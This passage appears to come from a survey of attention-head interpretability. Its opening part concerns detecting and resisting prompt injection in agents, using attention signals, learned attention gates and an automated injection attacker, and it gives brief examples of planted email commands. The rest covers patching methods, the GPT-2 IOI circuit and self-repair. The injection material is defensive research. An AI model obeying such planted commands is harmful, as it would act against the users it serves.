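Heads that shift *towards* the user's instruction during an attack seem to be common in agent tasks. On AgentDojo, they made up 41.7% of heads in Qwen2-1.5B and held 27.1% of AttnDA's total squared weight, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets. Some of the 41.7% is probably noise, because in so small a sample a head that ignores injections has a roughly even chance of appearing to shift this way. About a quarter of the heads did not keep a consistent direction when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the data.

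They also compared the full sets of head weights that AttnDA learned from each dataset. The weights from AgentDojo were nearly unrelated to those from the other datasets, with cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.17. Weights learned from two resamples of AgentDojo had an average similarity of 0.80, which suggests that sampling noise is not the main reason for the low similarities. The weights from the other datasets were moderately similar to one another, at 0.26 to 0.65. This analysis too covers only Qwen2-1.5B.

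AttnDA's 0.94 supports the idea that attention contains a usable signal in agent tasks, but not that there is a fixed set of "injection heads". When Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on anything other than AgentDojo, its average on AgentDojo was between 0.62 and 0.65. Anyone who reports that certain heads detect injections should therefore say which prompts were used to find them, and anyone deploying such a detector needs labelled examples from the setting where it will run.

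### Changing where heads read

All of these studies measure attention and leave the model alone. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, changed the attention instead. They label every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template, and give each head a small table of gates. A gate between 0 and 1 scales the weight that tokens with one label can put on tokens with another:

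$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{\gamma_{c_i c_j}\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} \gamma_{c_i c_m}\, e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the label of token $i$, $\gamma$ is the gate and $s_{ij}$ is the usual attention score. Suppose a head puts 0.40 of its weight on the user's request and 0.60 on an injection. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the weights become 0.40 and 0.06 before rescaling, and 0.87 and 0.13 after.

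With three labels, each head has nine gates, so Llama-3.3-70B has 46,080 in all. Shilov and colleagues trained only these gates and kept the model's 70 billion parameters fixed. The training examples favoured replies that followed the user over those that followed an injection.

To test the result, they trained another language model to write injections that would defeat each defence. The strongest attacker succeeded 99% of the time against the original Llama model and 1% against the gated one. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rates were 97% and 10%. With SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model on the same kind of data, attacks still succeeded 82% of the time against Llama and 85% against GPT-OSS-20B. The gates lowered scores only slightly on most tests of ordinary ability, but on one agent benchmark, with no attack present, the gated Llama model completed 18.3% of tasks, down from 33.7%.

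The gates affect only how heads divide their attention, and changing that division greatly reduced obedience to injections. This shows, as no focus score can, that where heads read has a causal effect on this behaviour, at least in these two models. However, the effect comes from all the gates together, so it doesn't show that any particular head is responsible.

It also matters which heads change. Shilov and colleagues tried a cruder version for GPT-OSS-20B that reduced attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head. On AgentDojo, when they reduced it to about a quarter, 11.1% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 60.8% of the user's tasks. When they reduced it to about a tenth, only 1.5% of attacks succeeded, but the model completed only 50.8% of tasks. The learned gates did better than this stronger setting on both measures, with 1.1% of attacks succeeding and 59.6%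 of tasks completed. A model has to read an email to summarise it, so reducing attention equally in every head interferes with the user's task as well as the attack.

Most of the learned gates shift heads' attention away from untrusted text, as the distraction effect would suggest, but a minority shift it towards that text. Shilov and colleagues suspected that this minority helps the model detect attacks. They tested the idea on GPT-OSS-20B with a task in which the model summarises emails and should flag any injected instructions. The original model flagged 11.0% of injections. It flagged 28.2% with only the minority of gates switched on and 3.6% with only the majority. With all the gates on, it flagged 3.1%, so the complete defence made the model less likely to warn the user of an attack. Every version obeyed fewer than 1% of the injections, so the task provides little evidence about which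 gates prevent obedience.

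## Removing and replacing heads to test for cause

The gates that Shilov and colleagues trained changed thousands of heads together. To show that one head causes a behaviour, a researcher has to change that head's output, let the rest of the model run, and compare the results. Methods differ in what they replace the output with and in which later components they allow to respond.

Much of this work used small, artificial tasks. The most studied is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model has to identify who receives something in a sentence. The model used was GPT-2 small, released in 2019, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

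### The task and the measure

A language model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how a model does this. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They paired each prompt with another from the same template that used three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Because no name repeats in the second prompt, it has no single right answer.

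The logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference because components add to logits, while the resulting change in probability depends heavily on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability from 1% to 7% or from 27% to 73%. Accuracy is cruder because it changes only when an answer crosses a threshold. The logit difference can also mislead, since an intervention that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

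### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest estimate of a head's contribution requires no intervention. Let $h$ be the head's output at the last position, $u$ a name's unembedding vector and $\sigma$ the scale that the final layer normalisation applies on this prompt. Leaving aside the normalisation's fixed terms, the head's direct contribution to the logit difference is

$$\text{DLA} = \frac{h \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})}{\sigma}$$

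A head that adds 1.5 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.3 to that of "John" scores 1.2. One ordinary run is enough to score all 144 heads.

Direct logit attribution measures what a head contributes directly to the answer's logit and misses its effects through other components. A head might record that "John" has appeared before, for a later head to use. Its score could be zero even if the model can't do the task without it. A high score doesn't prove that a head is important either, because later components might compensate if the head were removed.

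### Ablation

Ablation replaces the head's output and lets the change affect all later components. The simplest replacement is zero. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Michel and colleagues used this method in 2019 to test BERT's 144 heads one at a time, and found that most contributed little.

Setting a head's output to zero can mislead, because zero may be a very unusual output. Suppose that in one direction a head always writes between 4.8 and 5.2, and only the variation around 5 depends on the names. Later layers have adapted to a constant of about 5. A different name can change their input by at most 0.4, while writing zero changes it by at least 4.8, which is 12 times as much. If performance then collapses, it may have depended on the constant rather than on the information about names. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suspected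 a similar reason.

Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across the prompts and keeps information they share, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over the partner prompts, which have three different names. If they had averaged over the ordinary prompts, the replacement would still have carried the information that a name repeats. They also averaged within each template, so that each position had the same grammatical role in every prompt being averaged. An average can still be unnatural, because a head that writes one name at a time may never produce a mixture of a hundred names.

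Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt. The head did produce this vector, but the vector carries the other prompt's content. Swapping "John" for "Anna", for example, removes information about John and also adds information about Anna.

The right replacement depends on the purpose of the analysis. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) suggests zero ablation if the analyst wants to include the mechanism that makes the model predict that a name comes next, and mean ablation if the analyst takes that prediction as given and wants to know how the model selects the name.

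### Activation patching in both directions

If the other prompt is a carefully matched partner, resample ablation becomes one direction of activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda call this direction noising. It tests the removal claim: the experimenter copies a head's output from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one and checks whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests the production claim by copying the head's output from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one and checking whether the behaviour returns.

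The results can be completely different. Take a behaviour that depends on two heads:

| How the heads combine | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour needs both | Behaviour breaks | No change |
| Either is enough | No change | Behaviour returns |

An analyst who ran only one of the two experiments could conclude that neither head matters.

Denoising also tends to favour late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", because that output already reflects everything the early head did. Restoring only the early head's output does nothing if the corrupted prompt has also changed "Peace".

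Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt asks what country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching will miss a component that establishes that the answer is a country. Likewise, if one email contains the planted command "forward this inbox" and the other contains "delete this inbox" instead, a head that marks the sentence as a command will behave the same in both runs and appear irrelevant. Finding that head requires a second email with an ordinary sentence in place of the command.

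### Path patching

Patching a head's output affects every later component that reads it. Path patching restricts the change to one route, from a sending head to a chosen receiver, such as another head's queries or the final logits. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique under this name. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the partner prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLP layers recalculate.
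3. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only that input, and let everything after the receiver respond.

The resulting change in the logit difference measures the sender's effect through direct routes to the receiver. These include routes through MLP layers, because the procedure holds only the heads fixed. Even if the change is zero, the sender may still affect the receiver through a third head. The procedure also combines values from two prompts into an internal state that perhaps no single text could produce.

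### How GPT-2 small finds "Mary"

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, starting by path patching each head's route to them at the last position. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out because patching them sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction of its logit. To check whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors at name positions through each head's OV circuit. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers. Two other heads, the negative name movers, attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits.

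The researchers next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8, which mostly attend from the last position to the second "John". When they patched the paths from all four heads to those queries at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

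An S-inhibition head could tell the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from prompts that changed the name, the position or both. These were the resulting logit differences:

| Information about the name | Correct position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
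| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The sum $2.31P + 0.99N$ fits these figures well, where $P$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the inverted one, and $N$ is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, random or swapped name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

The last step traced the position information to its source. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values found two duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and two induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". The induction heads rely on previous-token heads, as usual, and they passed the standard test on repeated random tokens. But in this task their output marks a position instead of predicting the next word, so the label "induction head" alone would have been misleading about their role.

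The full circuit has 26 heads, including some weaker heads of the same types and eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing. To test it, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, and also the circuit's heads at positions where they were not supposed to act. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The researchers call this property faithfulness.

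They also tested completeness. If the circuit contains everything relevant, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit and the full model differing by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so by this test the circuit was still missing something large.

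The MLP layers stayed intact throughout. Removing every MLP after the first layer made the task impossible, so the result explains only the part of the computation that the heads do when the MLP layers are working.

Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to make a correct prediction. If the model avoids whichever name repeats, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause more errors. When they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day", the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

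### Later checks of the circuit

Miller and colleagues tested how much the score of 87% depended on the method. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating heads at every position gave lower scores than ablating them only at positions outside the circuit's specification. Cutting individual connections between components, which matches the proposed circuit more closely, gave a median well above 100%. Some combinations of methods gave scores below zero.

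The order of averaging also affected the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2/2.25 = 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

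A score near 100% can also come from leaving out heads that work against the right answer. A simpler version of the IOI circuit, without the backup heads and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. But it did worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of heads.

For unintended behaviour, the most worrying check comes from Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They used a normalised score:

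$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{empty}}}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference, and the empty circuit has everything ablated. The IOI circuit scored 0.956. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but on only 15.2% of those that the model gets wrong. The circuit answered the rest of those wrongly answered prompts correctly.

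The model makes few errors (884 in 100,000 prompts), so they barely affect an average. Errors also tend to be close calls, which a small inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse. Closeness can't be the full explanation, because a gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close.

The researchers then searched for missing heads and restored 63 combinations of head and position. On new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of similar structure, the share of errors reproduced was 17% to 41%. Some of the restored heads read the object in the sentence, although nothing in the original explanation suggested that the object affects which name the model chooses. When the researchers replaced what these heads had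 read from a word such as "bone" with what they would have read from "snack", the extended circuit gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced.

A developer investigating prompt injection or false answers usually cares about the cases where the assistant fails. A circuit that explains how the assistant normally follows its user may leave out the heads that matter in those cases.

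More than one circuit for a task may pass these tests, so it is safer to speak of "a circuit" than "the circuit". In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits used different connections but largely worked on one another's tokens. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing two settings of a discovery method reduced its circuit's overlap with the median circuit to 0.086, where 1 means identical.

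### Choosing heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another

Testing every head and reporting the one with the largest effect exaggerates that effect, because the head ranks first partly by chance on those prompts. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) show how to avoid this in *Copying Before Suppression*, which studies the same naming task in Pythia, a family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training.

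Early in training, Pythia models come to rank the repeated name above the correct one. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the correct name higher in only 31.7% of prompts, well below chance, with an average logit difference of −0.753. By the end of training, the difference was +3.790. During the dip, the model was still improving at predicting ordinary text. It rarely predicted either name as the next word at that stage, so the dip was in how it ranked the two names relative to each other.

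Dahiya and Blondin suspected that some heads were pushing the model towards the repeated name, and they tested this in four stages:

1. On one set of prompts, they replaced each head's output in turn. They kept a head if this raised the right name's probability and also its lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated third name. In the 160M model, 21 of 144 heads passed.
2. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and then fixed the selection. All 21 remained in it.
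3. They averaged each selected head's output over separate prompts with no repeated name, to use as its replacement. An average over many names avoids inserting one particular competitor, as a single prompt would.
4. They measured the effect on further prompts that shared no names or templates with those used for the averages.

Replacing the outputs of all 21 heads raised the logit difference by 0.804, with a 95% interval from 0.529 to 1.132. The effect was also positive in the 410M and 1B models and in a separately trained 160M model. The heads' original outputs were therefore harmful. On the stricter measure with a third name, the interval excluded zero in only two of the four models.

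This didn't show what the heads were writing, so Dahiya and Blondin replaced the heads' values at the first mention of the repeated name with those of a different name, and left everything else alone. In the 160M model, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.025 and the substituted name's rose by 2.257. The heads were copying whichever name they read. This result is much better evidence for the label "copying heads" than an attention pattern would be.

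They also compared the selected heads with 200 control sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers and similar in attention, output length and other properties. On these prompts the selected heads had an effect of +1.092, and no control set exceeded +0.056. In the separately trained model, the selected heads' effect of +0.319 would also have looked like a success without the controls, but the result was far less clear because the controls reached +0.316.

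Later in training, replacing the same heads no longer had a consistent benefit. By then another head, which lowers the repeated name's logit, had become important. Replacing this head at the end of training cut the logit difference from 3.790 to 1.131. Dahiya and Blondin point out that they chose the head because it had the largest such effect, so the size of the drop is not independent evidence.

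They therefore ran a different test, putting the head's final weights into the early model. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. Doing the same with eight other heads made it slightly worse.

### A checklist of controls

A claim that a head causes a behaviour is much easier to trust if the researchers have done the following:

- Choose heads, build replacements and measure effects on separate prompts. New names in old templates are a weak test, because rephrasing a prompt can produce a substantially different circuit, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports.
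- Compare the result with many random sets containing the same number of heads. Controls from the same layers, with similar attention and output length, are more demanding.
- Measure unrelated tasks and ordinary text. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), for example, tracks how much an intervention changes the model's predictions on unrelated text.
- Correct for the number of heads tested. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which turns a 5% threshold into 0.00035 for 144 heads and about 0.00001 for the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B.
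- Repeat the experiment with a different replacement and a different metric. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that both choices can change the interpretation.
- Report results for single prompts as well as the average, and score the model's failures separately.

A comparison with 200 random sets can't give a p-value below 1/201, or about 0.005. That minimum is too high for screening 144 heads with a Bonferroni correction, but low enough for one final test of a selection that is already fixed.

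### What the results justify

Suppose noising a head lowers the logit difference by 1.2 on new prompts, while noising random heads barely changes it. The researcher can say that the model's preference depends on this head's output, for prompts of this kind and relative to this replacement. If denoising the head also restores the preference, the researcher can add that its output is enough to produce that preference in the corrupted runs. Neither result shows that the head computed the information itself, because it may have received it from an earlier component, a possibility that path patching can test.

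A null result can be useful if it is precise. If the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.05 to +0.04 against a baseline of 3.56, deleting that head alone is very unlikely to do much on similar prompts. An interval from −2 to +2 would not rule out a large effect in either direction.

Even a precise null result doesn't show that the head plays no part. The partner prompt may not have changed what the head responds to, or another head may do the same job. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

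## Checking whether other heads take over

The three name movers write the correct name more strongly than any other heads in GPT-2 small, so a 5% loss can't be a measure of what they contribute. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats the removal with zeros in place of their outputs, and reports how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference before and after:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
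|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Other components, such as the MLP layers, supply the small remainder. The removal took away 2.52 of direct support, but the logit difference fell by only 0.28 because other heads changed their outputs. The eight backups account for about half of this compensation, and the other half came from heads outside that list, which on balance had been reducing support for the correct name.

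How much this matters depends on why someone removed the heads. A developer who hopes to stop a behaviour by deleting a head needs to know what happens after the deletion, so a small effect answers the question. A researcher who wants to know how the model normally produces the behaviour could wrongly conclude from the same small effect that the head contributes little, if other heads took over after the deletion.

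### From pruning to self-repair

The first sign of redundancy came from pruning, which means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller. In 2019, Michel and colleagues found that they could delete a large share of the heads in a trained model with little loss, and that some layers could work with one head. That same year, Voita and colleagues pruned 38 of the 48 source-side heads of a translation model, and its score on a standard measure of translation quality barely changed. Michel and colleagues deleted heads from a finished model, but Voita and colleagues kept training theirs as they pruned, so the remaining heads could learn new functions.

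Neither result shows why the heads were dispensable. Some may have been idle, others may have duplicated one another, and in a fully trained model the remaining components may have compensated for the removal. Wang and colleagues reported a clear case of this compensation in 2022 when they described backup name movers. They pointed out that it complicates the search for a full mechanism, because the structure a researcher finds depends on what they have already removed.

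In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer while the model completed factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. In their examples, replacing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the predicted word, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the predicted word's logit, also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

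Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They measure self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the loss, so removing a helpful head raised the right token's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single explanation for self-repair was unlikely.

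### Possible causes

Some of the recovery involves no response from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale that grows with the stream's length. A head often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and everything that remains then counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP parts run in parallel, Rushing and Nanda derive

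$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the removal. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a scale that shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale has hidden almost 40% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, on the tokens where a head matters most, rescaling offsets about 30% of its direct effect on average. Zero ablation is especially prone to this problem, so they suggest avoiding it or holding the scale at its original value during the experiment.

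A second cause is a later component that stops cancelling the head's signal. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head offset the loss of at least 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Copy-suppression heads can produce the same kind of recovery, because they have less to suppress once the name movers are removed.

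Finally, a later head may begin to write the missing information itself. Rushing and Nanda suggest, more speculatively, that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer works to improve. On this view, the first head able to do a job does it and writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is removed, the job is left for a later one. As evidence, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read, and the backups began moving names. But later heads did not seem to compensate for missing previous-token and induction heads in this way, so the idea probably doesn't apply to every job.

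### Removing the primary heads first

A dormant backup is hard to find because removing it from the intact model changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, released in July 2026, therefore measures each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads $S$:

$$\text{growth}_u = E(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ absent}) - E(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ present})$$

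Here $E$ is the size of the change in the model's logits when candidate $u$ is removed, with more weight on likely tokens. Suppose removing one head has an effect of 0.01 in the intact model and 0.09 once the primary heads are gone, while removing another has effects of 0.30 and 0.31. The second head is more important in both conditions, but the first is the better candidate for a backup because its effect grows by 0.08, compared with 0.01 for the second. Ranking heads only by their effect after the primary heads are gone gave an AUROC of 0.758 for finding the eight known backups in GPT-2 small. Subtracting their effect in the intact model raised it to 0.941. The best of the standard attribution methods applied to the intact model reached 0.665.

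An AUROC of 0.941 is weaker evidence than it sounds when only 8 of 141 candidates are positive. The method's top eight heads included four of the known backups, and its top twenty included six. Some of the apparent false positives may be real backups, since nobody has shown that the original list is complete. To test this, the experimenters removed the name movers and held other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. Holding the eight known backups this way lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the method's top eight lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of heads, although the random sets varied a lot.

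Head 10.6 (head 6 of layer 10), a known backup, puts 0.29 of its attention on the correct name in the intact model, which a heatmap would show. It adds only 0.07 to the logit difference there, but 0.21 after the name movers are removed. In this circuit, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers identified the backups with an AUROC of 0.93, without removing any heads. Backups in other circuits could, in theory, be invisible in the intact model.

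The method also depends on starting with the right heads. When it started from sets of three other heads, matched for how much their removal disturbed the model, the average AUROC was 0.40. Growth agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve further tests, which covered four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. For a behaviour nobody has mapped, researchers can use the ranking to choose which heads to test next.

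### Counterweights and doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair is counterbalancing that already happens in the intact model. On this reading, the later component always responds to the earlier one in a fixed proportion, and an ablation only changes what it responds to. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds gradually.

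Their dose measure puts every replacement on a single scale. Take two prompts that differ only in the relevant fact, and let $a$ and $a'$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and its partner. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value. If the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, then $m$ is 4. Replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, so this "removal" moves the activation past its value on the false statement. Replacing it with an average of 4.5 gives a dose of 0.25. Two studies described as removing a component may therefore have changed it in quite different ways, and the dose also varies between prompts within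 each study.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that between doses of −1 and 1, a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. For example, a counterweight with an own value of 0.2 and a slope of −0.5 contributes −0.3 in the intact model, 0.2 at a dose of 0 and 0.7 at a dose of −1. Someone who looked only at the first and last figures might report that a backup had become active, although the component follows the same rule at all three doses.

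The main test used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons by different doses and measured the contributions of 81 later components, mostly neurons but also directions within heads. They fitted a line for each component at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of the 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. Because the test doses lay between the fitted ones, the results are stronger evidence against a sharp switch than against a gentle curve. The proportion of negative slopes may not be typical, because the components were chosen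 for promoting or suppressing words related to truth.

Components do counteract each other in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families. But GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so cancellation between whole layers can't explain the backups found in that model.

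### Telling the two accounts apart

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small. They shifted the outputs of two name movers towards those from a prompt with the names exchanged, and measured ten later heads. Seven followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, a copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13.

Head 10.6, the backup from the earlier example, had a slope of just −0.012, with a standard error of 0.007. This may not contradict the earlier result, because the experiments differ. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed all three name movers and measured the head's direct contribution, while Ahmad and colleagues changed two and measured its total effect. Their swap also replaces one name with another, and a head that responds when no name has been written might not respond to the wrong name. The result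 also depends on the reference values, since all ten heads had measurable slopes under a second choice.

Three observations help distinguish a backup from a counterweight. One is what the component does in the intact model. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues highlight in the true-or-false task opposed the right verdict there. The known backups in GPT-2 small slightly supported the right name, since removing one of them from the intact model lowered the logit difference by about 0.05 on average.

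*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested partial removal by scaling the name movers down in four equal steps and measuring the effect of removing a backup at each one. That effect rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, almost exactly a straight line. The heads described as dormant therefore behave much as the dose account predicts. However, heads that each switch on abruptly at different points could also produce a gradual rise when averaged together.

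The third question is which signal the component responds to. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the name-moving heads' output from the input of selected later heads, while every other component still received it. Copy-suppression heads then suppressed less, as they do when the output is removed from the whole model. Backup heads responded to that full removal but hardly to this one, so they seem to depend on wider changes in the model.

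Both kinds of response can occur together. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten such heads from GPT-2 XL, other parts of the model made up 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32, other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 is a net total and may itself include components that had been opposing the answer. There is little support for the strongest version of the backup explanation, in which idle heads switch on. But the dose results don't show that every compensating head was opposing the answer beforehand, and in GPT-2 small at least some were helping.

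The distinction affects how to read a small ablation effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit difference, and a later component makes up 0.7 when the head is gone:

| Intervention | If the later component is a backup | If it is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the head | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Remove the later component | 0 | +0.7 |
| Remove both | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Remove the head, hold the later component fixed | −1.0 | −1.0 |

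The backup writes nothing before the head is removed and 0.7 afterwards, while the counterweight writes −0.7 before and nothing afterwards. With a backup, the single removal badly understates what the removed head was doing. With a counterweight, −0.3 is a fair measure of the removed head's net effect, and the direct contribution of 1.0 overstates it.

### A procedure for testing compensation

1. Remove each head singly and record its direct contribution as well as the effect of removing it. Repeat the removal with the normalisation scale held at its original value. A large direct contribution with a small removal effect is a reason to suspect compensation.
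2. Remove heads in sets. Find the heads whose effect grows after the first removal. Then, on separate prompts, remove these suspected backups, both alone and together with the original head.
3. Remove the original head again while holding the suspected backups at their outputs from the intact run on the same prompt. As a control, hold the same number of heads that hardly responded to the removal.

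The combinations then read as follows, where "small" and "large" refer to the loss of the behaviour:

| Head alone | Head and suspected backups | Head, with backups held fixed | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | Large | The other heads respond and replace the missing contribution |
| Small | Small | Large | The other heads are counterweights |
| Small | Large | Small | The other heads were already doing the job |
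| Small | Small | Small | No sign that the head matters on these prompts |
| Large | Large | Larger still | The behaviour depends on the head, and compensation hides part of its effect |

The third row can arise in more than one way. Suppose two heads both copy a planted command, and either is enough to make an email assistant obey it. Removing the first head then has no effect, while removing both stops the attack. Holding the second head fixed makes no difference, because it was already copying the command before the first was removed. The same results appear if only the second head copies the command. Removing the second head alone distinguishes the two cases, because the assistant still obeys if both heads copy the command but stops obeying if only the second does.

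Three small effects are convincing only if the head's direct contribution is also small. Otherwise, something outside the tested set, such as an MLP neuron, may be compensating, or the behaviour may be spread across too many components for any few heads to matter.

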